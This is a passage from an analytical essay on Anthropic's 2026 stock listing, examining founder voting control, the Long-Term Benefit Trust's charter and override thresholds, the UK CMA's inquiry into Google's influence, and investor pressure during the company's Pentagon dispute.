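A fall of that size is possible because customers can leave at any time while the compute bills stay fixed, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. But Anthropic was not relying on investors' money to fund its operations in 2026. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion, and that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year.

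The protection will shrink as Anthropic's bills grow. Based on Anthropic's estimates, its commitments after this first year average about $117 billion a year through 2030, so the entire proceeds of the listing would cover roughly one of those years. Anthropic can also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to pay rent on leased chips. That is more than Google and Amazon together have left to offer, but Rijo reports that the loans carry 9% annual interest in normal conditions, while Amazon's older notes carry none.

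Cash reduces Anthropic's dependence on investors more than its dependence on suppliers. The company can now turn down an investor's money fairly easily, but it cannot buy chips that nobody has made yet. It also now has public shareholders, who cannot outvote the founders but can sell their shares, which would lower the value of the stock Anthropic uses to pay its staff.

### Founders whom investors cannot outvote

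The founder share gives Anthropic's co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, a further defence against outside investors. They also own at least 17% of the Class A stock, which brings their total to nearly 59% of the vote. Amodei votes the shares of two charities too, under proxies that Rijo describes as irrevocable. An investment fund that campaigned for faster releases or tried to replace Amodei as a director would lose as long as the founders agreed among themselves.

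*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that this arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but warns that it leaves decisions about safety and acceptable use to a small group. Both can be true because the founders can ignore investors whether they want less caution or more.

Companies have used structures like Anthropic's for very different ends, depending on what the people in control want. Lichtenberg compares Anthropic's structure with those of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the New York Times. The family that controls the Times has used its special shares to protect the newspaper's journalism from investors. Zuckerberg's votes at Meta have let him spend heavily on projects that many shareholders disliked, and few people would call that a safeguard for the public.

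Anthropic's founders have strong financial reasons to want growth. Their shares were worth about $139 billion at the listing price, nearly as much as Google's stake. Their pledge to give most of their wealth away weakens this motive, but a founder who plans to fund good causes may still want the shares to rise. A founder may also favour speed without any pressure from investors, out of a sincere belief that Anthropic should stay ahead of less careful companies.

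The Trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, is supposed to guard against this. In its registration statement, Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four current trustees made a career in AI safety research. They may still judge well whether the founders are keeping their word, but on technical questions, such as whether a new model is safe to release, they would depend heavily on Anthropic's own staff.

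## What the evidence shows about investor influence

The Trust can restrain Anthropic only if the people it restrains cannot take its powers away. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the Trust because PBC status alone does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders. The Trust would not solve that problem if stockholders could abolish it whenever they disliked its choices.

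### The 2024 argument that investors could override the Trust

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (May 2024), Zach Stein-Perlman criticized Anthropic for disclosing the supermajority override but not how large a majority of stockholders it required. He thought a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to reach it. They might never need to use the power, because trustees who knew about it could avoid decisions that would provoke them. He also took the secrecy as a bad sign, since Anthropic would benefit from publishing the terms if they were strong.

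One reader suggested the opposite explanation, that Anthropic's trustees might really be able to defy investors and the company might not want to advertise this six months after OpenAI's board had tried to dismiss Sam Altman. Another replied that the major investors probably knew the terms already. Others objected to the word "powerless", because a body can have real powers that others can limit.

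The Trust's designers had already explained the override. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, John Morley and his co-authors called it "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees, and said the required majority would rise as Anthropic gained experience and its technology became more powerful. Some check is sensible, because the trustees choose their own successors and, without one, nobody outside the Trust could correct it if it went badly wrong. Stein-Perlman accepted that some other group might need power over the Trust. He objected to not knowing who had it or how easily they could use it.

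### What the charter required

Stein-Perlman soon obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), he quoted the conditions for amending the parts that gave the Trust its powers. Stockholders could meet those conditions in either of two ways, and both became harder in November 2025.

| Period | Route 1: separate majorities | Route 2: one general vote |
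|---|---|---|
| Before November 2025 | More than half of the founders' voting stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the other voting preferred stock | At least 75% |
| From November 2025 | At least 75% of the founders' voting stock, 50% of the Series A and 75% of the other voting preferred | At least 85% |

Both routes expressly excluded nonvoting preferred stock. Google's shares had no votes, and Amazon's position was then mostly loans, which carry no votes either. So the worry about Google and Amazon was mistaken, at least as far as the charter went. Venture investors' voting stock counted, but they needed the founders' support for the first route and a very large majority for the second.

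An amendment also needed the approval of 75% of the directors, or four members of a five-person board. From November 2024 the Trust could elect three of the five. Once it had filled those seats, any amendment to its charter powers needed the support of at least two directors whom it had chosen and could remove. This requirement hardly fits the description of a failsafe against the trustees. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic was describing a separate power in the trust agreement, which it had not published.

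Investors' money helped the Trust gain its majority early. The charter set the date at May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The eight months ended in November 2024. Amazon's first $4 billion made up much of the money raised.

But the Trust was slow to use its powers. It planned to elect a director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the appointment of Jay Kreps until May 2024. Kreps resigned in May 2026, and loops found his seat still empty that October. Each vacancy weakened the Trust without any investor having to act.

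Stein-Perlman also worried about a clause that let Anthropic and some large, long-standing stockholders "enforce" the Trust. This kind of trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, so the law has to give someone else the right to sue if the trustees break its terms. An independent reader told him that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He remained somewhat suspicious, but after studying the share classes further he tentatively called the voting thresholds "super reasonable".

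### Who can override the Trust now

Just before the listing, loops read the latest charter and found no way for stockholders to override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Any power to act without the trustees therefore had to come from the trust agreement. Anthropic filed that agreement publicly on October 26, 2026, and Rijo lists both it and the founders' agreement among the exhibits to the registration statement.

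The old thresholds may no longer apply after the listing. The first route counted two groups of preferred stock, but the new structure has five classes of common stock, so Anthropic presumably had to rewrite that route. The summary of share classes on the cover of the registration statement gives no threshold for an override.

The co-founders' voting share nevertheless limits who could use an override. They have nearly 59% of the general vote, counting their Class A shares, and all other Class A holders have about 41%. If the override still requires 75% or 85% of that vote, outside investors could not reach either threshold without founder votes. The founders would need about two fifths of the outside votes to reach 75%, and nearly two thirds to reach 85%.

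Outside investors would be in a stronger position if the co-founders deadlocked and the founder share followed the Class A vote. They hold at most about 82% of Class A, so if they all voted together they could reach the 75% threshold without any co-founder's vote, but not the 85% threshold. If Google and Amazon had by then sold all their shares to unaffiliated buyers, outsiders would hold about 87% and could reach 85% too. That would take a deadlock, two enormous sales and near-unanimity among thousands of investors, so the danger is remote.

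Google and Amazon would have more influence if the trust agreement counted nonvoting shares. Their combined 28% would fall far short of a supermajority but could block an override that required 75%. The agreement is unlikely to count those shares, since the 2024 charter expressly excludes nonvoting stock.

Anthropic's registration statement gives employees a vote only on "certain limited matters", so Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust is too broad. But the Trust could lose its majority through a vote on the designated director.

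If employees blocked a candidate for an empty designated seat, the board could have three directors chosen by the Trust and three by the general vote. Before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie. If that rule still applies, the founders and employees could deny the Trust its majority and give Amodei the deciding vote. But they could not abolish the Trust or replace its other three directors this way.

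The Trust's power is also limited. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI points out that under the registration statement, the trustees have no authority over strategy and day-to-day management, so they would have to work mainly through the directors they choose. The charter that loops read did give the Trust's directors a chance to intervene, by requiring Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

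Stein-Perlman's complaint about secrecy was justified while Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. His point about unused threats still holds, but it now applies mainly to the founders. Trustees may avoid confronting the founders, who control half the general vote and can contest the seat that gives the Trust its majority. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expects the listing to put growing pressure on this structure. Under the voting rules, investors who want to weaken the Trust would almost certainly have to persuade the founders first.

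### The UK inquiry into Google's influence

Investors can also influence a company without votes, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked for signs that Google had done so. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (November 19, 2024) concluded that Google had not acquired material influence. This is the lowest level of control in UK merger law, the ability to materially affect a company's policy without owning it or holding a majority of its votes. The CMA could have taken jurisdiction on this point if it believed Google *might* have such influence, so its finding carries some weight.

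The CMA first examined Google's shareholding and board rights. Google had no voting rights and could not appoint a director, and its convertible notes could convert only into nonvoting shares. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, none of the Trust's members had ever worked at Google.

A side letter, first signed in October 2022 and last revised in August 2024, gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues". The CMA discovered this only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon's investment. The published decision redacts examples of these issues and two further rights in the letter.

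The CMA accepted that consultation rights could help an investor influence a company. But other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Google's expertise might also have given its advice extra weight, but the CMA reasoned that Amazon and other investors had expertise too. It also found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its commercial policy.

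The point about other investors is more convincing for competition than for safety. Amazon would have no reason to help Google promote Gemini at Claude's expense. But both might prefer an earlier Claude release, and then a second investor with consultation rights would add to the pressure.

The CMA found that Anthropic had avoided relying on one company for compute, distribution or funding. Amazon was its main cloud provider in 2023, customers could buy Claude through Amazon or directly from Anthropic, and several investors were funding it. The CMA acknowledged that a supplier can have material influence even without an exclusive contract. It had said in an earlier case, about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, that a compute contract could create this influence if the developer became dependent on the supplier. But Google's agreements with Anthropic did not give Google this influence.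 For example, they did not require Google's consent to Anthropic's decisions.

The strongest evidence came from the companies' internal documents, which outsiders rarely see but a regulator can demand. The CMA reviewed "a significant volume" of them and found frequent contact between Google and Anthropic, mostly about technical work under the compute and distribution agreements. The documents did not suggest that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy.

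Internal documents are much more likely to show what an investor asked for than what managers chose not to propose. If Google had asked Anthropic to delay a product, someone would probably have written it down. If Anthropic's managers never proposed a product because they expected Google to object, there might be no record. Under its own guidance, the CMA can consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy that might cause conflict with an investor, but it does not examine that factor separately in its published reasoning. It does cite Anthropic's statement that it does not base its commercial strategy on investors' business interests, but a company under unspoken pressure would probably say the same.

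The inquiry also covered commercial policy in general, so it did not test whether Google had affected decisions such as how long Anthropic evaluates a model before release. The CMA removed the size of Google's stake, the value of the compute commitment and Google's share of Anthropic's compute from the published version, so readers cannot judge how close Anthropic came to depending on Google in 2024.

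The CMA decided only that it had no jurisdiction over the Google partnership "in its current form". Its finding about voting rights still holds because Google's shares remain nonvoting. Its finding about dependence is out of date because Anthropic has since signed far larger contracts with Google and added other large suppliers. The CMA had closed its separate Amazon inquiry in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined share of supply were too small to give it jurisdiction, which left the question of Amazon's influence open.

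### Investors in the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, one of Anthropic's safety commitments became expensive for its investors. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the military and with defence contractors. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

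According to reports by Reuters, Semafor and Fortune, some investors urged Anthropic to de-escalate, and Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. An industry letter expressed concern about the government's treatment of the company. The reports describe no comparable role for Google.

Anthropic kept its limits on military use despite serious costs, which is the best public evidence that investors do not control its safety decisions. Investors, including Amazon, had a clear financial reason to want the dispute over those limits settled, and if they could have ordered Anthropic to settle, they would have had good reason to do so.

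The episode was a milder test than it first appears, though, because an investor can ask a company to de-escalate without asking it to give up its principles. Some investors may have wanted only a more diplomatic tone or a quicker return to negotiations. The industry letter pressed the government, so some of the industry sided with Anthropic on the designation. Amazon's interests were mixed, since it sells cloud services to the government but also profits when businesses can buy Claude freely.

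There is also no public record of what Jassy told Amodei. He may have offered advice, sought a concession or asked how the dispute would affect Amazon's customers. An investor without a vote can also take its complaints to the government, as Jassy reportedly did before the crackdown in June.

Anthropic had also stated its limits publicly, so giving them up would have damaged its reputation with staff and customers. Investors would face less resistance over a decision that outsiders never hear about. Anthropic could shorten a round of safety tests by two weeks, or decide against proposing a new restriction, without breaking any public promise. Its refusal to yield to the Pentagon is weak evidence about how it makes such decisions.
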